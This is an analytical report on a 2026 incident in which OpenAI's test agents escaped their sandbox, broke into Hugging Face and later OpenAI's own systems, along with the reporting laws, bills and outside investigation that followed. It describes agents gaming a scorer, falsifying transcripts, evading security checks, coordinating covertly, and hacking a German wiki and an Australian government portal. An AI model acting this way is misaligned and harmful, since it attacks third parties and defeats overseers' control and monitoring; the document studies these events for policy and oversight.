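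The lessons of the breach depended on the answers. If the sandbox was weak, other developers could avoid a repeat by building better ones. If the instructions strongly encouraged the agents to succeed by any means, the test's designers would need to change them. If neither was true, the fault would be mainly in how OpenAI had trained the models, and they might behave the same way in ordinary use. OpenAI had disclosed that the test prompted models to pursue advanced attacks but had not published the prompts. On July 27 Delangue called for the release of the agents' activity records so that outsiders could study them, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026).

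### Did the law require a report?

Of the three state laws on reporting critical safety incidents, only California's was in force in July, so only it could have required OpenAI to report anything. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, had applied since January 1, 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets the RAISE Act's effective date at January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but developers will not have to publish a safety framework or undergo audits until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

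The choice of state hardly affects the main question, because the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and New York's law both repeat the four categories in California's definition almost word for word.

| Category of critical safety incident | Operative words | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | "results in death or bodily injury" | No injury, and no sign that anyone took OpenAI's weights |
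| Harm on a very large scale | "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | "causing death or bodily injury" | No injury |
| Deception of the developer by its own model | "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" | Uncertain |

The second category depends on the definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.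 The breach was the kind of event this category covers, but its damage was far below either threshold. An agent could break into one company after another without creating a duty to report under this category, as long as no single incident crossed a threshold.

The remaining category, deception, is the only one that does not require anyone to have been harmed. An incident must meet all three of its conditions, and Arnold and Llerena tested the breach against each.

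**Deception of the developer.** The model must have deceived its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A student who climbs through a window at night and steals exam answers has done wrong, but she hasn't obviously deceived anyone until she hands in the answers as her own work. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met this condition, since they got past OpenAI's restrictions and then tried to complete its test with stolen information. But the agents may simply have used every means available, and in July the public could not tell whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

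The stolen answers also may not count as deception under the law. They might mislead whoever marks the test, but the law covers only deception that subverts controls or monitoring, and OpenAI could argue that a test of ability is neither. The deception must also be of the developer. The "decoy activity" that Hugging Face had mentioned in the intruder's log sounds like concealment, but decoys inside Hugging Face's systems would have misled Hugging Face.

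The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were in an evaluation that encouraged them to hack, but OpenAI had designed it to measure attacks on the targets in the test. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had planned for an attack on a real company. They concluded that the breach arguably met this condition, which seems the easiest of the three to meet.

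**Increased catastrophic risk.** Lastly, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet. Skill at hacking makes an agent more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI, and stealing some test answers is far less serious than causing 50 deaths. A cautious lawyer would probably agree with them, but California would have a reasonable argument that the incident met the condition. The condition concerns risk, not harm, and the agents had just done two of the three things in the definition of catastrophic risk by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading their developer's control. OpenAI had itself written that the breach implied the hacking skills seen in tests "do apply in real-world settings".

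If later evidence showed that the agents had hidden their actions from OpenAI, it would remove most of the doubt about deception. It would also slightly strengthen the case that the condition on catastrophic risk was met, because a developer will find it harder to stop a model that conceals what it is doing. It would not affect the condition about evaluations. On August 26, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) disclosed that the models had "communicated through unauthorized channels". This suggests concealment but does not establish it, since a channel can be unauthorised without being secret. The outside investigators' findings in August are also relevant to whether the agents hid their actions.

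Under this category, a developer must know whether its model deceived it before it can know whether it has to report. Better deception will take longer to discover. Arnold and Llerena objected that the duty to report should not depend on information that reports are supposed to produce. California requires a report within 15 days after the developer discovers a critical safety incident. If OpenAI learned of concealment only in August, it could argue that the 15 days began then, weeks after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems.

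### What a report would have contained

If OpenAI had decided on July 21 that the breach did qualify, it would have had to tell California's Office of Emergency Services the date of the incident, why it qualified, and whether it involved internal use of a model, along with a "short and plain statement" of what had happened. OpenAI's blog post was already more detailed than that. The office must review such reports, but the act gives it no power to demand the agents' transcripts or question the company's staff. The maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

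The public would not have seen the report either, because California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous, combined information once a year from 2027. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from public records whether OpenAI filed one. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that members of the public can also submit reports. Hugging Face could have sent one itself, though the office may choose whether to read it.

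The other two laws, in New York and Illinois, will require faster reporting, within 72 hours of the developer having enough facts for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. New York's new AI office may also consider requiring more information by regulation, including about what happened after an incident, and this could matter more than the deadline. The office could ask many of Arnold and Llerena's questions without waiting for legislators to amend the act, though only about incidents that meet the act's definition.

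Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, went further than Arnold and Llerena. In *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), she wrote that the public knew about the breach only because the two companies disclosed it voluntarily, and that no existing policy on frontier models would have required anyone to alert the public or the government. Her claim is slightly too strong, because California's deception category might have applied. Her larger complaint is that policy concentrates on the release of new models. By mid-2026 the White House was in effect requiring safety tests before release, but these would have done nothing about a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

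California does require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from their own internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. But the developers carry out the assessments and write the summaries themselves. Toner proposed testing each company's best internal models, perhaps every quarter, with the tests now used before a release.

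Arnold and Llerena would change what triggers a report, so that developers report events from which the government or the public could learn about risk: unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in hacking or biology, and security failures. Theft of a model or loss of control would count even if nobody was harmed. The obvious objection is that the government would receive many trivial reports, as hospitals do. They replied that a wide category is reasonable when each report is short, that developers could report less urgent events periodically or in anonymous batches, and that lawmakers could keep narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. This deals fairly well with the burden on developers, but less well with the burden on the agency.

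They also wanted authorities to have investigative powers. Even a long reporting form will leave some questions unanswered, because nobody can predict every detail that will matter. In July they treated these powers as a supplement to better reporting and suggested that outside auditors could do some of the fact-finding. They called for a separate federal agency in September.

### Two federal bills

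On July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission, members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills on frontier AI. Their sponsors had begun work earlier, though both bills looked like responses to the breach. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on its lead sponsor's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The FRONTIER Act grew out of an earlier draft, and Jay Obernolte's office quoted a co-sponsor who credited researchers and civil society groups with improving it.

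The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes from Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It uses the same four categories as the states but does not require injury for two of them. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or any loss of control would count as a critical safety incident. Developers would have to report within 72 hours to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security.

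The breach would probably qualify as a loss of control. The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions and attacked a company unrelated to the test, apparently without OpenAI noticing for days. Most people would call that losing control of them, but the bill does not define the term, and OpenAI could reply that it could have shut the agents down at any time. Arnold and Llerena had warned that "loss of control" was hard to prove and arguably did not fit this breach. Adding a sentence to the bill stating that an agent's escape from a sandbox counts would settle the matter.

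Even with that sentence, the federal government would learn little more than California does. The bill would require developers to report only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and would leave further details to later regulations. It would not give the under secretary subpoena power or any other means of demanding evidence. It would also override the three states' reporting rules, so developers would have one set of requirements instead of three. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, but New York could not require more information than the federal government does.

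The AI Kill Switch Act is mainly about stopping dangerous systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it with Moran, who had introduced an incident reporting bill a month earlier. It would require the largest developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Grounds for an order would include loss of control, attempts by a model to conceal its abilities, and conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage. These death and damage thresholds are much lower than those in the state laws. A developer that ignored an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

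For an investigator, the most useful part of the bill is its duty to keep records. A developer would have to report an incident within 15 days and preserve the model's weights and telemetry (data recorded about the system's operation). Investigators could then rerun the model and check the developer's account of what its agents did. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) described the aim as keeping forensic records so that others could investigate attacks and learn from them. The state laws contain no comparable duty. California requires developers to keep the full text of safety documents that they publish with redactions, but not the logs of an incident. OpenAI kept its prototype in encrypted form after the breach, though California's law did not require it to.

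The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the breach. Its definition of a covered incident generally excludes events during red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and other structured testing. TechRepublic noted that OpenAI's agents had been taking an internal test, so the breach might not have justified a shutdown order. If the duties to report and preserve records depend on the same definition, they might not have applied either.

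Some exclusion for testing is necessary, because developers routinely provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a company that had to report it every time would soon look for it less. The states' exclusion is better drafted because it covers only evaluations designed to produce the behaviour in question. Moran's own June bill is also narrower on this point. A simple fix would be to end the exclusion as soon as a test affects anyone who has not agreed to take part. The exclusion would then still cover a model that attacks a dummy company inside a sandbox, but not one that attacks Hugging Face.

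### The first demands for an official inquiry

Neither bill would have required anyone to investigate the breach that had already happened. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, led a coalition that wrote to President Trump to ask for an official inquiry.

J.B. Branch, who directs AI policy at the consumer group Public Citizen, wanted Congress to hold immediate hearings. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) wrote that Congress should obtain all the relevant incident reports and technical findings. Branch particularly wanted to know what happened after Hugging Face repelled the agents and before OpenAI discovered the activity on its own systems. This is a good question for an outside investigator because OpenAI alone had most of the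 evidence and the answer might embarrass it.

Public Citizen's open letter followed on July 31. More than 40 organisations signed it, along with ten individuals, most of them academics. The organisations included Carson's and Steinhauser's groups, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and a number of local climate groups. The signatories asked members of Congress to investigate the breach immediately and to examine whether the development and testing of frontier AI need stronger legal safeguards and independent oversight. They also wanted states to remain free to adopt stronger protections, which would be hard to reconcile with the FRONTIER Act's override of state reporting laws.

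The signatories argued that voluntary arrangements such as the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group formed after the breach, could not compel companies to take part or guarantee an independent evaluation. The same objection applied to the review OpenAI had announced two days earlier, because OpenAI had chosen the reviewers and agreed the terms with them. The signatories wanted Congress itself to investigate, and did not ask for a permanent investigative body.

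## August 2026: the outside investigation that OpenAI allowed

OpenAI's chosen reviewers were already at its San Francisco offices when Public Citizen's letter appeared on July 31. The company had agreed on terms on July 29 with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how they misbehave, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that nobody can fully trust. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, carried out the investigation. Their 91-page report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

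### How the inquiry worked

The day before the agreement, METR had published its own ideas for this kind of inquiry. It wanted AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour and investigate the worst cases, The Decoder reported, by asking what motives drove the agents and how training and deployment had produced those motives. OpenAI agreed to an inquiry into the motives but not into how training had produced them. The investigators could answer seven questions:

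- which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them only for testing or meant to release them
- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned, and how their reasoning changed
- whether they took active steps to conceal what they did
- whether they collaborated, and how
- whether the design of ExploitGym, the hacking test, contributed to the misbehaviour

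OpenAI had requested the last question. It was worth asking, but the answer could also shift some responsibility from OpenAI's training to a test that outside researchers had designed.

The investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, most of them extremely long. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so OpenAI's staff supplied the data they asked for, and they could study the logs only in the company's offices. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for OpenAI's models.

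### How new evidence changed the report

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts the company had picked. They asked for more and received about 200, but they got the full record of messages only late on the last day. In their first draft they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. On August 3 they asked for a much broader set of transcripts, and offered to publish without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI preferred that they publish without it, saying the broader set would take substantial extra time to assemble, but it invited them back for August 5 and 6.

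On their second visit, the outside investigators checked how complete the transcripts were. They took 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each of the 15. They found only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, and its own larger check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, a method likely to miss anything its staff did not yet know about.

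OpenAI then assembled about 1,200 transcripts by a simpler rule, taking the runs of the hacking test that had used the agents' main message board that week. The investigators returned on August 15 and 16 and repeated their check. This time they had transcripts from the agents that wrote well over 95% of the messages.

The investigators learned from the new records, only on this third visit, that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They also found that they had mistaken the name of a leading agent for the name of a project phase. Cotra said their view "changed in big ways" over the six days, according to a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express. Only on the last day did the investigators understand the complicated way the agents had organised themselves.

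OpenAI deserves credit for continuing to supply data, since it could have stopped after the first draft. But under the original two-day plan, the public would have received a report based on less than half the evidence. A subpoena would have let the investigators insist on the full set from the start, but they would still have needed to know what to ask for, which they worked out only by studying the incomplete set.

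### What the investigators found

Hugging Face had at first described its intruder as a single AI agent. The investigators counted about 1,200 agents that communicated with one another, of which about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate them, but they found an unintended way to leave messages in shared software. About 95% ran on the unreleased prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They divided the work and passed notes to successors as their runs ended. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results might help the others.

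The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI had said in July that the breach was an attempt to steal the answers to a test, but the agents had worked out how to produce those answers days before the attack, within hours of finding one another. They had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had got each answer and fail them for cheating. They spent most of their effort on this problem. Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key and then go looking for the surveillance footage, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. OpenAI had never switched on the check they feared, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

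The evidence for this motive is good but less clear-cut than the headline finding. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30, but the investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. OpenAI's account differs mainly in emphasis. In its August 26 post, the company agreed that most of the agents already had the right answer but still called looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident.

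**Awareness.** In the transcripts, agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and then carried on. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This contradicts Fortune's suggestion in July that the models might not have regarded their actions as cheating. A few agents refused to take part or held back from a particular step. None told a human, and the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

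**Concealment.** Agents deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, and the investigators saw no sign that any agent had managed to rewrite its earlier record. The agents were mainly trying to fool the scorer. They also often reasoned about evading automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people.

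This affects whether California's law required OpenAI to report the breach. The law's deception category does not obviously require a human victim. Agents that falsify their own transcripts and try to evade their developer's security checks come much closer to meeting it than agents that only steal test answers. There is still doubt about increased catastrophic risk, but much less about deception than there was in July.

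**Instructions and test design.** The instructions told the agents to use one specified flaw in the target software and warned that they would fail if they used any other approach. But OpenAI had given many of them tasks that nobody could complete. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the required way. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents with large computing allowances had days to look for another way through. This explains why the agents were looking for a way to cheat. To explain why they were willing to attack a real company to do it, someone would have to examine how OpenAI trained them.

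### What the terms kept out

The agreed scope excluded training, as well as OpenAI's safeguards, handling of the incident and planned fixes. The investigators also could not examine how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a broader pattern or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. An air-crash inquiry with these terms could have established that the door plug on the Alaska Airlines flight lacked its bolts, but could not have investigated the factory to find out why.

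The agreed dates also limited the investigation. They ran from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records the investigators read were from July 7 onward. OpenAI chose July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. That was a reasonable end point for an account of that attack, but it left out the next six days, when the agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The New York Times that these later break-ins were probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

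The cut-off also slightly weakens the findings about the agreed period. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator control of the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out because they had no transcripts from after the cut-off.

The investigators also could not run the main model, and OpenAI said that even its own researchers had no access to it. Restricting access to a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but it ruled out experiments the investigators might have run, such as giving the model tasks it could solve or telling it explicitly to stop if it got stuck. A public investigator would probably want to keep access restricted but allow supervised experiments.

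**Redactions.** OpenAI had agreed that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed only 30 in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model. It reviewed the drafts in four rounds and commented on emphasis and tone as well as facts.

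The investigators had one useful safeguard, a statement at the front of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a note in the text. They said it had not. This is an improvement on METR's (2025) review of OpenAI's safety tests of a freely downloadable model, when a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its post for the company's approval. But in 2026 OpenAI, the company under investigation, still decided which of its secrets the public needed to know.

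**AI analysis.** The three investigators could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. At first, OpenAI's safeguards against hacking interfered with the work, and the investigators had to ask OpenAI for a version without them. Hugging Face had run into the same problem with other companies' safeguards when it studied the attack. OpenAI also limited how fast the investigators could work, but it had raised the limit tenfold by their third visit.

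The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One of those agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, but the analysis did not make clear that this was malicious. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because "the board" had approved the action. Semafor pointed out that "the board" was the attacking agents' message board. Greenblatt jokingly called the inquiry a "slop-vestigation", and Wijk called the analysis "very credulous".

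A more serious worry is that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the investigators did not think it had deceived them, but they had no way to confirm this. They checked samples by hand, though the material was hard to interpret without much context. Using another company's model as well would have been an obvious precaution. A public body would have just as many records to review, and would have to pay for its own computing. The $400,000 that METR used in six days is about 3% of the Chemical Safety Board's recent annual budget.

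The investigators disclosed in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions, although they stood by their substantive conclusions. The disclosure was honest, and nothing suggests that they published anything they thought false. But readers cannot tell which judgment calls were affected or what the investigators would have written without this worry. Any investigators who need a company's invitation would face the same problem, however principled they are.

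### OpenAI's own report

The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job. At 37 pages it was much shorter than theirs, but it covered the whole period from May to July and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It answered one of the main questions left over from July, which was whether earlier incidents had given OpenAI reason to expect the breach. OpenAI set out this sequence:

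- In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another. By May 26 some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour at around that time.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents taking the hacking test, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On July 4, heavy activity by agents knocked out part of the research system. The next day staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it, and took it offline. They removed the weakness they had found, and testing resumed on July 7.
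- On July 8, agents got out again by a different route. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.
- On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- On July 19, agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. An alert that day led staff to the agents, and on July 20 they connected them to Hugging Face.

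Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings, which look like the most important disclosure. OpenAI explained that the leaders responsible for the response in early July had not understood the significance of the agents' messages, even though another team had seen such messages in May. The report does not explain why that knowledge did not reach the leaders. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

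The account of July 19 also describes how a different unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control. So the problem was not confined to one unusual prototype, and the METR inquiry could not look into it.

OpenAI also disclosed more about the causes than one might expect. In its accompanying post, it wrote that a training run which contributed to the prototype had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, and that unauthorised communication between agents had risen during training. OpenAI had not been running its monitors for agents' written reasoning on these tests, and it calculated that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It now expects staff to pause an activity after the most serious alerts unless they can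 establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, though all of it is plausible and much of it is unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it easier to believe. CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, but OpenAI describes it in its report as one of the experts hired to assist the company's lawyers. Companies often hire consultants through lawyers, partly because this can help keep the consultants' work confidential.

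In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI had still not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR had described the instructions without reproducing them. Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from its systems.

### The critics and the replies

OpenAI held all the evidence, and the investigators' only real leverage was to walk away or to describe the gaps in public. The New York Times wrote that OpenAI had "dictated the terms" of the investigation, which is a little strong, since the same article described the terms as carefully negotiated and OpenAI extended the visit twice. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejected trade secrets as an excuse, arguing that if outsiders can examine nuclear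 and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property, they can examine AI systems too.

On September 1, Fortune (2026) asked why the investigators had only six days, such a narrow scope and no access to the main model, and why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the agents' logs. The investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. They attributed the missing part partly to automatic resets of the agents' computing environments, which wiped recent records, but could not fully explain the rest. They found no evidence that OpenAI had withheld anything from the transcripts.

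Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had led dozens of members of Congress in writing to OpenAI on August 10. The letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar complained that the company had yet to release the relevant logs, and called for hearings and a full congressional investigation. OpenAI replied on August 31, largely by pointing to documents that were already public. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release. He listed questions that OpenAI had not answered, including:

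- how many times its models had reached the internet without permission during training or tests
- how it had classified the models under its own safety framework before the test began
- whether it had shared information about the breach with law enforcement or any government agency
- what had become of the credentials and data that the agents took

OpenAI could probably answer most of these questions from its own records, but the METR inquiry had no authority to ask them. Casar was less fair in saying that OpenAI let its evaluations continue after the July 5 warning, because it had paused a number of them and restarted on July 7. He gave OpenAI and Anthropic until September 15 to respond (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). A letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force, so OpenAI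 could again decide how much to say.

OpenAI's spokesperson told The New York Times that the company had invited the researchers in and supported the publication of their report. The spokesperson called the collaboration an important precedent and said OpenAI would use what it learned to improve its support for future investigations. METR called it an excellent precedent and praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions and finding data during an unusually busy period.

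The inquiry corrected the public account of the agents' motive and revealed the scale of their cooperation within four weeks, while the NTSB usually takes more than a year. Other companies could easily have refused to let anyone in. But the inquiry is a weak precedent, because it doesn't oblige OpenAI or its rivals to allow another. Cotra, who had seen the arrangement first-hand, told Axios that the industry needed rules "enforced uniformly and fairly", though she was speaking about minimum standards for AI development as well as investigations.

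The table compares the terms of the inquiry with what NTSB investigators could demand after an air crash.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB after an air crash |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an inquiry | OpenAI invited the investigators | The law makes the board responsible for every civil aircraft accident |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about events from June 26 to July 13 | The board follows the causes wherever they lead, including to the factory and the regulator |
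| Access to records | OpenAI supplied data on request, and the investigators studied it in OpenAI's offices | Investigators can copy records, remove objects and issue subpoenas |
| Preserving evidence | The state AI laws imposed no duty to keep the logs | The airline must keep wreckage, recordings and maintenance records until the board takes or releases them |
| Witnesses | Nine researchers who agreed to talk | Anyone with relevant knowledge |
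| Testing | No access to the main model | The board alone decides when and how to test evidence |
| Outside help | OpenAI's AI model, computing credits and staff | The manufacturer's technical staff, under the board's direction |
| Trade secrets | OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | The board can disclose a trade secret if a key finding, a recommendation or the cause depends on it, after at least ten days' notice |
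| Company's role in the report | Four rounds of comments and redactions, including comments on emphasis and tone | Parties check facts and may propose a cause, but take no part in the analysis or the vote |
| Recommendations | OpenAI's planned fixes were out of scope | The board recommends changes but cannot impose them |
| Time | Six days on site, with publication four weeks after the agreement | Usually 12 to 24 months |
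| Next incident | Investigators need another invitation | The board needs no invitation |

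## September 2026: the call for a federal investigative agency

Arnold and Llerena's article came out in The Guardian 13 days after METR's report and relied on its findings. In July the two lawyers had treated investigative powers as a supplement to better reporting. METR's inquiry had since shown that three outsiders could learn a lot in six days, but also that OpenAI could exclude much from their review. Arnold and Llerena now wanted a public body that could investigate without the company's permission.

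### What Arnold and Llerena asked for

The progressive news site Common Dreams covered the article the same day, with a headline about "experts" calling for a new federal agency. The only experts it quoted in favour of one were Arnold and Llerena. They had asked for "a federal body", which could mean a new agency or a new office within an existing one.

Common Dreams added its own warning that people would soon be unable to control AI. Arnold and Llerena's argument, as the site quoted it, doesn't depend on that claim. They accepted that the Hugging Face breach was less severe than a plane crash, and they attributed the limited harm from AI agents so far to luck. The site also overstated one finding when it wrote that the agents hid their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers. METR found that the agents mainly aimed to fool an automated scorer and rarely reasoned about hiding from people.

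The proposal would give the federal body:

- the power to compel documents and testimony
- enough money and technical staff to do the work
- access to the AI systems involved
- the ability to bring in outside specialists such as METR

It would also place limits on the body, mostly for the developers' benefit:

- It could open an investigation only when an event met a clear trigger.
- Each investigation would have to stay within the incident.
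- The law would protect certain confidential information.
- A single agency would investigate, with priority over others, so that a company did not face several inquiries into the same facts.

The last of these is harder to arrange for AI than for aviation. The NTSB has priority over other federal agencies unless investigators suspect a crime, which they seldom do after an air crash. But breaking into someone else's computer is normally a crime. If Congress copied the NTSB's rule, the new body might have to give way to the FBI in the very cases that prompted the proposal. Congress would need to let both investigate at the same time, or say that an intrusion by an agent under test does not count as a suspected crime until someone finds evidence that a person intended it.

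### The argument

Arnold and Llerena's case rests on four premises:

1. Serious AI incidents will happen again.
2. No federal agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate them.
3. Investigations that depend on a company's consent are too weak.
4. Accident boards such as the NTSB show that a public body can do this work while respecting companies' legitimate interests.

If all four are true, Congress has a good reason to give some federal body the powers on the list. Showing that the body has to be new would take a further argument.

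### More incidents come to light

When Arnold and Llerena wrote, they could already point to separate cases in which agents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had hacked third parties. The premise about recurrence looked stronger by the end of September, after a month of disclosures, mostly about OpenAI.

In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a researcher and former trader, searched the open web for traces of agents acting without permission. *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, an Outlook Business article that drew on a Reuters investigation, reports that they found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. For about two months, starting in May, the agents had used the site as a message board to exchange advice on cheating in tests and avoiding notice. The agents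 tried to keep going when a moderator began deleting their pages in June.

The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents was circumstantial at first, as the technology site TNW stressed. About half the account names referred to OpenAI, and the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to the company. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, but that does not fully address the allegation about executives.

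A researcher at King's College London called the activity a hacking attempt, and OpenAI disagreed. OpenAI has a point about the posting, since anyone may edit the site. But the messages matter more to an investigator than where the agents posted them, because they were an early sign of the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach. The public did not hear of them until September. On September 9, Fortune (2026) reported that the Nightingale researchers had found a dozen more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had acted without permission.

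**The Australian portal.** On September 24, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website that publishes statistics on health spending. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to find figures on public spending on medicines. When the site blocked access to some information, the agent got in without authorisation. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but no personal records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, compared the data to something behind a fence that was not particularly high, but he was worried that the agent had got past it without being asked to.

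OpenAI's delay in reporting the break-in angered the Australian government more than the loss of data did. OpenAI noticed the activity in August and told Australia on September 10, in an email to a general-purpose address. It said it had spent the intervening time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Reports disagree about when the break-in happened. ITPro gives June, Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* gives June 18, and KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives July 18. Australia was therefore told either twelve weeks or nearly eight weeks after the break-in.

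Even then the government did not know what had happened. One minister said that officials had not been confident they understood the agent's actions until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on September 22, twelve days after the email. Albanese was still assuming in public that the agent had a commercial purpose. The government could examine the records of its own website, but it depended on OpenAI to explain the agent's behaviour.

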